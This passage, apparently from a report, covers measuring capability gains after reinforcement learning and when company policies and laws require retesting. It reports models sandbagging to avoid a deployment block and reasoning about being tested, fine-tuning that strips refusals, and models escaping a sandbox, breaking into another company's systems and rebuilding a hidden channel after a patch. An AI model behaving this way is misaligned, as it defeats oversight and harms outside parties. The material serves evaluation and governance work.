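The prompt can also make the baseline score too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's official chat template, the standard layout for a conversation, substantially lowered its base models' scores. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test by 19.4% compared with the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular RL papers against official or standardized results for the same starting models. Most of the papers had under-reported the starting score, and some of the trained models did worse than a properly tested baseline. Worked examples in the prompt and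 the recommended sampling settings would have recovered much of the difference without training.

Graders also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit which found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by rule-based checkers were correct. Someone should therefore read a sample of the rejected answers from each checkpoint.

How much a format gain matters for safety depends on the task. A person can read an answer outside its box, so boxing it adds no danger. An agent that writes its commands in the wrong form is less able to act, although an attacker might fix that with a short program.

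### Refusals and guesses

Safety training can hide a gain. Suppose the helpful-only version of a model improves from 30% to 45% on a hacking test during an RL run, and the released version then refuses 40% of the tasks. If it refuses easy and hard tasks equally often, it will score 27%. A developer who compares that with the original 30% will see a 3-point loss instead of a 15-point gain.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, showed how easily refusals can be removed. They fine-tuned Llama models on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on open-ended questions about dangerous chemistry fell from 80% to 8%, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice chemistry test barely changed (54% to 52%). The 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 46% to 8%, and its accuracy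 stayed at 64%. The models evidently had the knowledge even when they refused to answer. Accuracy on the open-ended questions is less informative, because there were only 39 of them and the automated grader was unreliable. It recorded one model as answering 18% of the questions correctly and refusing 84%, which adds up to more than 100%.

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate what someone could do after stealing the weights, fine-tuning the model or tricking it into complying, while results with them show how well the safeguards work against ordinary requests. Readers need both to see that a model with dangerous skills and reliable refusals might be acceptable behind a monitored interface but not as published weights.

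One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, either that the model can't do harm or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers also have to plan for future models, so it helps to find out whether safeguards work before they are needed. The case for reporting both is especially strong after RL, because the released model's score can stay flat while its underlying skill rises.

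Testing a model without safeguards is different from testing it before RL. Developers often train skills and refusals together, so there may be no saved checkpoint with all the final skills and none of the refusals. In that case, they have to make a separate helpful-only version, and should confirm on harmless tasks that it is as capable as the released model.

RL can also make models less likely to abstain when they lack the answer, which raises scores if wrong answers aren't penalised. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492, and an RL-trained reasoning model of the same size left 63. Their accuracy on questions both attempted was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%). DeepSeek-R1 also left far fewer unanswered than DeepSeek-V3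 (81 against 480), but its accuracy on the shared questions was higher (34.6% against 27.5%), so R1's gain was at least partly real.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model's mathematics score could rise sharply even when its rewards carried no information about which answers were right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with GRPO under five different rewards.

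| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues think random rewards brought out Qwen2.5-Math's existing habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. It wrote code in 65% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% after training on random rewards. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without training. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

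Leaked test problems can also explain a gain. Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems. It improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the network and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting neurons there. They also found signs of the same contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B.

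Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports them in Llama and QwQ models too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues found them on newly generated problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, and repeated the training 16 times. A checkpoint from the end of general pretraining gained 2.9 points on average, while a slightly later one, which had begun training on more carefully chosen text, gained 13.7. The later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 57%. Most runs gained far less, so random rewards are an unreliable way to train a model, but some of the ability they bring out is real.

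If a gain disappears on fresh problems, it is an artefact. A gain that persists matters for safety, even if the reward was nonsense. Leaked answers can also hide a gain, because an earlier checkpoint that already reproduces them will score too high and leave little room for improvement. Test problems may also get into the RL tasks. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* presents the first systematic study of how to detect this, but a developer can simply search its own training tasks.

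A weak grader can produce a false gain even on new problems. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), coding tests accepted some incorrect programs, which inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points. Stricter tests removed the inflation. Gupta and Joshi report a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. A rising training reward is therefore weak evidence of greater skill, and developers should check a sample of apparent successes by hand.

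### Time, tools and attempts

Published comparisons sometimes give the RL model many attempts and the base model only a few. Tu and colleagues found that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared when both models had the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same version of the test.

The conditions can also differ by accident. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a default setting switched off a model's reasoning during a test, and four graphics processors produced four hours of mislabelled results. Nothing crashed and the numbers looked plausible, so the researchers noticed only because they had rerun the baseline the same day and a figure that had been 24% came out at 1.1%. This is why rerunning the earlier checkpoint alongside the new one is a good habit, even when a stored result exists.

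Testing both checkpoints with the same word limit can hide a gain. RL often makes a model reason for longer, so a limit that suits the earlier checkpoint may cut the finished one off before it answers. It is better to test both at several limits and compare how their scores change. To learn what training changed, a developer should compare the checkpoints under equal conditions. But the decision about safeguards should depend on the finished model's best performance, with whatever time and tools an attacker could give it.

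### Tests that are too easy

A checkpoint that already scores 94% can gain at most 6 points, however much more capable it becomes, so failure rates are more informative near the top of the scale. A rise from 94% to 99% cuts failures by five-sixths, which could make a large difference in an attack with many steps. For example, the gap between OpenAI's recent models was small on short hacking tests but very large on a full network attack.

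The highest score a model can realistically get on a test may also be below 100%. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, have wrong reference solutions. If the answer key for a dangerous-capability test has similar errors, a model that has mastered the subject might level off around 90% and appear to have room to improve. Testers should inspect the remaining failures and add harder tasks before the RL run, so that the earlier checkpoint is scored on them too.

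### Awareness of being tested

RL can make a model think more about how others will judge its work. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a part of o3's RL training that rewarded capabilities and came before any safety training. The share of responses in which the model reasoned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. But metagaming, OpenAI's broader term for reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring, rose on both. It also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning was not the cause.

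This can raise or lower scores, which makes them harder to interpret. A model that reasons about hidden tests may check its work more carefully, or look for a way to fool the grader. A model that expects a high score to have bad consequences may fail on purpose. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about evaluation increased during RL, but not in a version where scoring *below* the threshold had that effect. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the first version was 1.7% late in this RL training and 10.8% in the released o3.

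If a model whose true score is 60% deliberately failed 10.8% of the questions, it would score about 53.5%, which could hide a gain of more than 6 points. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary capability tests, which don't threaten the model with consequences. Testers can look for it by asking the same questions twice, stating opposite consequences each time, and comparing the scores.

Reading the model's reasoning also helps, but finding nothing suspicious in it is only weakly reassuring. In a test where o3 could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7% after later training, and misaligned behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or just stopped writing such thoughts down.

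### How many tasks a comparison needs

A larger sample doesn't correct any of these errors. Lyu's 30.6-point gain on 500 questions would be statistically significant, although two-thirds of it came from format. Even after a developer has accounted for the artefacts, the remaining difference could still be due to chance.

Suppose a checkpoint solves 12 of 40 tasks (30%) before RL, and the finished model solves 18 of another 40 (45%). The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation. The pooled success rate is 37.5%, so

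z = (0.45 − 0.30) / √(0.375 × 0.625 × 2/40) = 0.15 / 0.108 ≈ 1.4

By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If RL had changed nothing, a difference this large in either direction would still turn up about 17% of the time. The number of tasks needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from p₁ to p₂ is roughly

tasks per checkpoint = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

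To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% at the two-sided 5% significance level, a test needs about 160 tasks per checkpoint (7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225), if the samples are independent. With only 40 tasks, the chance is about 29%.

Giving both checkpoints the same tasks ensures that neither gets an easier set. The analysis then depends on the tasks where their results differ. If the finished model solved six tasks that the earlier checkpoint failed, and failed none that the earlier one solved, an exact test gives a 3% probability that chance would produce a result this lopsided. If it gained eight tasks and lost two, the scores would still be 30% and 45%, but the probability would be 11%.

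Repeated attempts reduce the luck within each task. For shared tasks,

standard error = √[(V + 2W / attempts) / tasks]

V is how much the true gain varies between tasks, and W is the average variance of a single attempt at a task. The table assumes V is 0.04, W is 0.10 and the true gain is 15 points. The last column is the smallest gain the design would detect 80% of the time.

| Design, with 40 tasks per checkpoint | Standard error (points) | z for a 15-point gain | Detectable gain (points) |
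|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, 1 attempt | 10.7 | 1.4 | 30 |
| Different tasks, 10 attempts | 8.3 | 1.8 | 23 |
| Same tasks, 1 attempt | 7.7 | 1.9 | 22 |
| Same tasks, 10 attempts | 3.9 | 3.9 | 11 |
| Same tasks, 100 attempts | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9 |

Ten attempts at each of the same 40 tasks would be enough to detect this gain reliably. Going from 10 attempts per task to 100 adds little, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 40 tasks. Counting the 400 attempts as 400 independent tasks would overstate the evidence, as would counting ten near-identical tasks separately.

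A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that there was no gain. In the original example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 36, so the data are compatible both with no change and with a model that has more than doubled its score. A developer who wants to claim that nothing important has changed should decide in advance how large a gain would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below it. Suppose that figure is 10 points and the measured gain is 2. With ten attempts at the same 40 tasks, the interval is about −6 to +9.6, which just rules out a gain of 10. With one attempt at different tasks, it is about −19 to +23, so a gain of 10 is still possible.

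Developers who test many skills will also get false alarms. Even if RL changed none of 20 skills, about one would be likely to show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Statisticians often prevent this by demanding stronger evidence from each test, but that would make real gains easier to miss. For dangerous capabilities, keeping the usual threshold and repeating any worrying test on new tasks is safer.

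## When company policies and laws require a new evaluation

A developer can confirm that a gain is real and still have no clear duty to act on it. Most rules that call for new tests do so when a model is released, on a fixed schedule, or when the developer judges that the model has become much more capable. Some laws apply only above a certain amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training), which is a poor guide to how much a short RL run has changed a model. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring new tests whenever further training materially changes a model.

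Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, tested it and released it. The developer then spends three weeks on an RL run that rewards coding and uses another 10^24 operations, or 2% of the earlier total. General benchmark scores barely change, but the model's success rate on a hacking test rises from 15% to 45%. Company policies and laws differ on whether the developer must run full hacking tests before releasing the new version.

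### Company policies

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models in public use on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any model that only staff use if Anthropic judges that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports.

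Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also produce one, and publish it within 30 days, when an internal model is found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

These rules might not require a new evaluation of hacking ability after the hacking run. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking. The new version's general skill has hardly changed, so Anthropic could reasonably decide that it is not "significantly more capable". If the release came just after one report's coverage date, the next report to include the model could be about seven months away, and it would not have to discuss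 hacking. In practice, Anthropic goes beyond this policy by testing its new models for hacking and publishing the results in their system cards.

OpenAI tracks hacking directly under its *Preparedness Framework*. The company will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. Version 2, from April 2025, applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and to smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The hacking run belongs in the last group, but OpenAI would have to notice the gain first, so this kind of rule works only if the company runs a quick test after every update.

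The levels are also far apart, so a model that improves from just above High to just below Critical may have become much more dangerous without requiring a new class of safeguards.

Because the Critical level applies during development, a developer who tests only the release candidate may find out too late that a model has reached it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased Astra model might be Critical for hacking. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned RL run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, and began rewriting its safety rules.

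OpenAI has since moved towards a trigger based on RL itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and on to release. The model from the hacking run would need such a review however little compute the run used, but the review might not include new hacking tests.

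Staff use matters because a company's strongest models can stay internal for months. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. A rule that applies only at release would not yet cover any of them.

Internal use can also show that earlier tests were inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI discovered the failures during limited use by staff, paused access, and built new tests from them. For such a model, an unexpected incident is a better reason to retest than the amount of compute used.

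Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, the minimum capabilities with which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 company policies, lists hacking among the risks that version 3.0 of the framework covers. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that tests can give warning before a model reaches them. A tripling of hacking success should qualify as a material improvement, but the company has to measure it and make that judgement.

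### European and state law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model in the example exceeds that threshold. Its developer can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter covers hacking.

Signatories must assess a model fully before release. During development, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, compute or the stage of training. After release, they must update the assessment if the model's capabilities change materially, and the Code gives further post-training as an example of a cause. They must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For their most capable models, signatories also generally update their reports at least every six months.

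The Code is unusual in requiring a safety margin that accounts for capability gains after the assessment, though developers choose the size of the margin. It also requires measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The hacking run would require a new assessment under these rules. A developer could dispute what "materially" means, but it would be hard to argue that a rise from 15% to 45% is immaterial.

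Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on the original provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly 17 times the compute of the RL run. An outside company could therefore produce the same jump in hacking skill without taking on those duties. The original developer can't rely on this exemption, because the Commission treats the developer's later training as part of the same model's life cycle.

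California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and RL. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

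These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but they write it themselves. It must explain how they assess dangerous capabilities and how they decide that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. SB 53 does not prescribe a hacking test, a checkpoint to evaluate or a margin for later improvement.

Training the model in the example took 5.1 × 10^25 operations in total, including the RL run, so it is not a frontier model under SB 53. If training had already taken 2 × 10^26 operations before the RL run, the law would have applied, and whether it required a new evaluation would have depended on the developer's own definition of a substantial modification.

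New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same compute threshold as California's law and largely follows it, so it would not cover the hacking run either. A US developer also has to check current federal requirements, which these state laws do not replace.

| Rule | What calls for a new assessment | Version it covers | Margin for later gains | Is the hacking run covered? |
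|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Every 3–6 months; release of a significantly more capable model; a riskier internal model | Models in public use and some internal models | No fixed margin | Not clearly |
| OpenAI's framework and November 2026 rules | Planned release; a major internal agent; an unexpectedly large gain; moves to staff use and release | Release candidate, and models in development for Critical risks | No fixed margin | Yes, if OpenAI detects the gain |
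| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | First external release; a later version with material gains | Version for release | Alert thresholds below the critical levels | Yes, if the company judges the gain material |
| EU Code of Practice | Chosen points in development; release; material change; generally six months for the most capable models | Checkpoints in development and the released version | Required, but the developer sets the size | Yes |
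| EU guidelines for outside modifiers | Modification with over a third of the original compute | Modified model | None | No |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Released version, with separate summaries on internal use | None required | No, because total compute is too low |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | None required | No, for the same reason |

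### Why compute triggers can miss the gain

A fixed compute threshold applies to a model's total training compute, most of which usually comes from pretraining. The developer in the example would need to do 50 RL runs of the same size before the model reached 10^26 operations. Another model already at 9.95 × 10^25 would cross the threshold after one such run, even if the run only made its answers more polite.

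RL experiments that are expensive by academic standards can still fall far below the Californian compute threshold. Khatri and colleagues' largest mathematics run took 100,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU performed 10^15 useful operations per second, the run used about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, or 0.4% of the threshold.

Some of the most capable models may now be below that threshold. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. McCandlish is in a position to know, so this is better evidence than outside estimates of the company's compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes RL.

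On those numbers, most of the year's Claude models would not count as frontier models under SB 53. The EU would still presume that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. backslashN concludes more broadly that the figures are bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply to the post points out that McCandlish's statement covers most models, not all, so Anthropic may well have used more compute for its strongest ones.

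Replacing compute with pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, would not solve the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a given standard in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on RL, so a limit based on loss alone can't account for what RL adds.

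General capability can rise substantially while pretraining loss barely changes. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports almost the same pretraining loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. It also reports about the same loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, with index scores of 127 and 142.5. These comparisons don't isolate RL from other post-training, but a trigger based on loss would have registered almost no change in either case. The summary also lists the worry that a limit on loss could push developers towards more RL, which might be more dangerous.

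### Anthropic's earlier rule

Anthropic once had a rule for re-evaluating models that was meant to cover both larger training runs and improvements after pretraining. From 2023, it repeated its full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or three months of accumulated post-training improvements. In October 2024, it extended the three-month interval to six months.

Effective compute includes gains from better methods as well as added operations. If a developer triples its compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. This measure may still miss the hacking run, which raises actual compute by a factor of only 1.02. To reach a fourfold increase, the developer would have to treat the improvement in skill as equivalent to a further 3.9-fold rise. It is unlikely to do so if it relies on general benchmarks, which barely moved. Three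 weeks of RL would not meet the time limit either, unless enough earlier improvements had accumulated.

Other developers had similar rules. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase or after three months of fine-tuning progress. These numbers differ widely, which suggests that nobody had a firm basis for choosing one.

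Tests under Anthropic's first policy were also supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, meaning that effective compute could rise sixfold before a model reached a dangerous capability. With a new assessment at every fourfold rise, the model would still be a factor of 1.5 in effective compute short of that capability at the next test. This assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute, and a skill that appears suddenly during RL could use up the whole buffer between tests.

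The buffer proved difficult to apply. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict one with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version uses the Risk Reports and extra analyses instead of the fourfold trigger and a fixed buffer.

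The new rules are better suited to models used internally, and a regular report doesn't depend on compute. But they rely more on Anthropic's judgement. With the company's records, an outsider could in principle check whether effective compute had risen fourfold, but would find it much harder to show that Anthropic was wrong to judge that a model was not "significantly more capable".

### How specific the frameworks are

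*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria from AI safety and other high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Two parts of the assessment are relevant to later gains from post-training. The first, risk analysis, includes the thresholds at which a developer must act. Stelling and colleagues argue that these thresholds should have safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. The median score for risk analysis was 17%, and a policy combining the best practices would have scored 39%. The second part, risk treatment, includes continued monitoring of a model against its thresholds. Its median score was 21%, and a policy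 combining the best practices would have scored 54%. The scores cover broad areas, so they do not measure how well a policy handles RL in particular.

METR's comparison of the same period found that all but three of the 12 policies (those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA) addressed how often to run evaluations. Only seven addressed how to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. A company can therefore have a testing schedule without a commitment to bring out those capabilities.

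Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their written commitments, not on whether they kept them or whether the commitments were any good. The scoring also involved judgement, and it predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the 34% describes a policy no longer in force. A developer with a vague policy may still test thoroughly, but an outsider can't use the policy to predict whether it will.

Vague commitments matter more now that laws refer to them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a framework calls for new tests "as appropriate", a regulator would struggle to prove that the developer should have run them after a particular RL run.

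OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, but the company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not. An evaluator therefore has to check both, because a model below a legal threshold may still need tests under the Preparedness Framework.

### The case for simple triggers

Compute thresholds have advantages despite these failures. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. This leaves time to book testers and prepare safeguards. The calculation takes almost no work, and a model can't lower the result by underperforming on purpose. An auditor can check the figure against hardware records. A high threshold also spares small developers the expense of complying with rules aimed at the most capable models.

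Dates are even easier to check. Anthropic disclosed that it once finished its evaluations three days after the three-month limit, which anyone with the dates could have confirmed. Nobody can measure how late a company is in deciding that a model has become "significantly" more capable. A calendar rule also catches gains that add up over several updates, even when each is too small to notice.

However, Anthropic moved from a three-month cycle to a six-month one because it found that the shorter cycle pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. But a longer interval allows more RL runs between assessments. A developer could complete eight three-week runs like the one in the example within six months.

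Capability triggers are based on what matters, the model's abilities, but their reliability depends on how well the test measures those abilities. A developer who elicits a model's skills badly will miss the gain and conclude that no further testing is due. Capability triggers also give a company some reason not to test thoroughly, since a high score brings delay and expense. Compute and calendar triggers don't have this weakness, because they apply before anyone knows the result.

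A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must have a testing policy, and a calendar limit can set the longest gap between full assessments, but neither can show that a particular RL run was harmless. To check individual runs, a rule could require a short set of automated tests after every substantial RL run, however much compute it used, and a full assessment if any score rose by more than a set amount. In the example, a quick hacking test would have found the jump from 15% to 45% without anyone having to predict whether a coding run was likely to improve hacking ability.

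## Deciding which checkpoints and which skills to test again

Company policies and laws set only a minimum, so a developer still has to decide what to test again after an RL run. In most cases, it should test a domain in full if the model's last score there plus the largest gain the run could plausibly produce reaches the alarm level. The developer should make this decision before the run starts and keep testing while it continues. In July and September 2026, OpenAI's models got out of restricted environments during internal testing and training, so tests at release would have come too late.

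### The procedure

1. Record what the run rewards. List each group of tasks, its share of the training, how the grader scores it and which tools the model may use. Include small groups, since a few thousand coding problems changed how a mathematics run affected planning.
2. For each dangerous domain, mark the evidence that this kind of training improves it as strong, mixed, weak or unknown. Persuasion after coding RL is "unknown", because nobody seems to have run the experiment.
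3. Take the domain's last score and the plausible range of gain. The score should come from the checkpoint immediately before the run, with refusals removed. The range can come from repeated attempts or from the developer's earlier runs.
4. Choose a full test, a short screen or no new test.
5. Set the latest point for the next test, both as a number of training steps and as a date.
6. Name the people who may stop the run, and write down the score at which they should do it.

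The rule for step 4 is

full test if: last score + upper plausible gain ≥ alarm level

A full test covers all of the domain's automated tasks and any in-depth work the domain requires, such as a complete attack simulation or sessions with experts. A screen uses a fixed sample of the automated tasks so that its scores can be compared with earlier ones. If the developer can't justify an upper bound on the capability gain, it should run the full test.

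The rule doesn't determine whether a domain needs a screen or can go untested. One workable convention is to double the upper gain and skip the domain only if the total still falls short of the alarm level. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers that trail the leading laboratories, also starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. After narrow RL, a screen has to cover the dangerous domain itself, not just general skills.

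Step 1 needs little new work if a developer already reviews its training tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, describes checking RL environments before training for rewards that a model could get by cheating and for instructions that don't match the reward. Anthropic separately checks for tasks that might encourage a model to seek power, and monitors episodes during the run. Someone already reviewing the tasks could also note which dangerous skills each one exercises.

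The record will still have gaps. Anthropic had not measured how well its check worked, and it knows that some faulty environments got through. If a coding task has a loophole that a model can exploit only by tampering with its sandbox, the run may reward the model for hacking even though it is listed as "coding". The developer should correct the list when monitoring turns up something unexpected, then repeat the later steps.

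### An invented example

Suppose a developer plans 3,000 steps of RL on coding tasks. The figures in the table are invented, and scores and gains are in percentage points.

| Domain | Evidence of spillover | Last score | Upper plausible gain | Highest plausible score | Alarm level | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Strong | 34 | 25 | 59 | 50 | Full test |
| Biology | Weak | 62 | 10 | 72 | 80 | Screen |
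| Nuclear weapons | Weak | 20 | 5 | 25 | 70 | No new test |

Biology has by far the highest score, but hacking gets the full test because it is the only domain that could plausibly reach its alarm level. Biology gets a screen because doubling its upper gain would raise its score to 82%, just over the alarm level. Doubling the upper gain for nuclear weapons would raise that score to only 30%.

The screen's result replaces the last biology score. If it is 66%, another run like this one could take the model to 76%, so another screen will be enough after that run. If it is 71%, the next run could take the model to 81%, so a full test will be needed after it. A result above 72% would mean the forecast was wrong, and the developer should run the full test immediately.

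A small screen could easily miss a change of this size. A screen with 200 questions and ten attempts at each would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, if the results vary as much as in the earlier calculation for 40 tasks.

Several small gains can add up, so each time the developer skips a domain's test, it should add the upper estimate of the gain to that domain's previous score. In the example, it would assume a nuclear weapons score of 25% after this run and 30% after the next. If every run could add as much as 5 points, the domain would need a screen at the ninth run.

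The timing comes from the margin between the last score and the alarm level. For hacking this is 50 − 34 = 16 points. Suppose the fastest gain the developer has ever observed was 4 points in 500 steps. Then

longest gap between tests = 16 / 4 × 500 = 2,000 steps

The developer must therefore test hacking again by step 2,000, with a third of the run still to go.

In practice the gap should be shorter. The score of 34% is an estimate, and if its confidence interval extends to 40%, the margin is only 10 points and the gap is 1,250 steps. The developer also has to allow for the time the test takes. If it takes three days and training continues at 250 steps a day, another 750 steps pass before the score is available. To have a result by step 1,250, the developer needs to test the checkpoint from step 500.

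This calculation assumes steady progress, but gains can jump, as they did in the programming experiment described earlier. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* makes a similar point about pretraining. It cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that something else could change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less, which would fall between tests run at each fourfold increase. We can't reliably infer RL test intervals from those multiples, but a schedule based on average progress could also miss a jump between tests. If an earlier run had once gained 12 points in 500 steps, the 16-point margin would be used up in only about 670 steps at that rate.

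Tracking how far a model gets through simulated attacks, even when it doesn't finish them, can give some warning of a jump in capability. The testing schedule should restart whenever the training run changes, for example when the developer adds new tools, harder problems or a higher limit on answer length.

### Why testing before release is too late

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal hacking test. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The harm came from a dangerous-capability evaluation itself. Before running such a test, a developer needs some idea of how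 skilled the model already is to know how secure the test environment must be.

There had been warning signs in training. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models had accidentally been given impossible tasks and, without any instruction to hack, used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed the cheating after it caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the attack.

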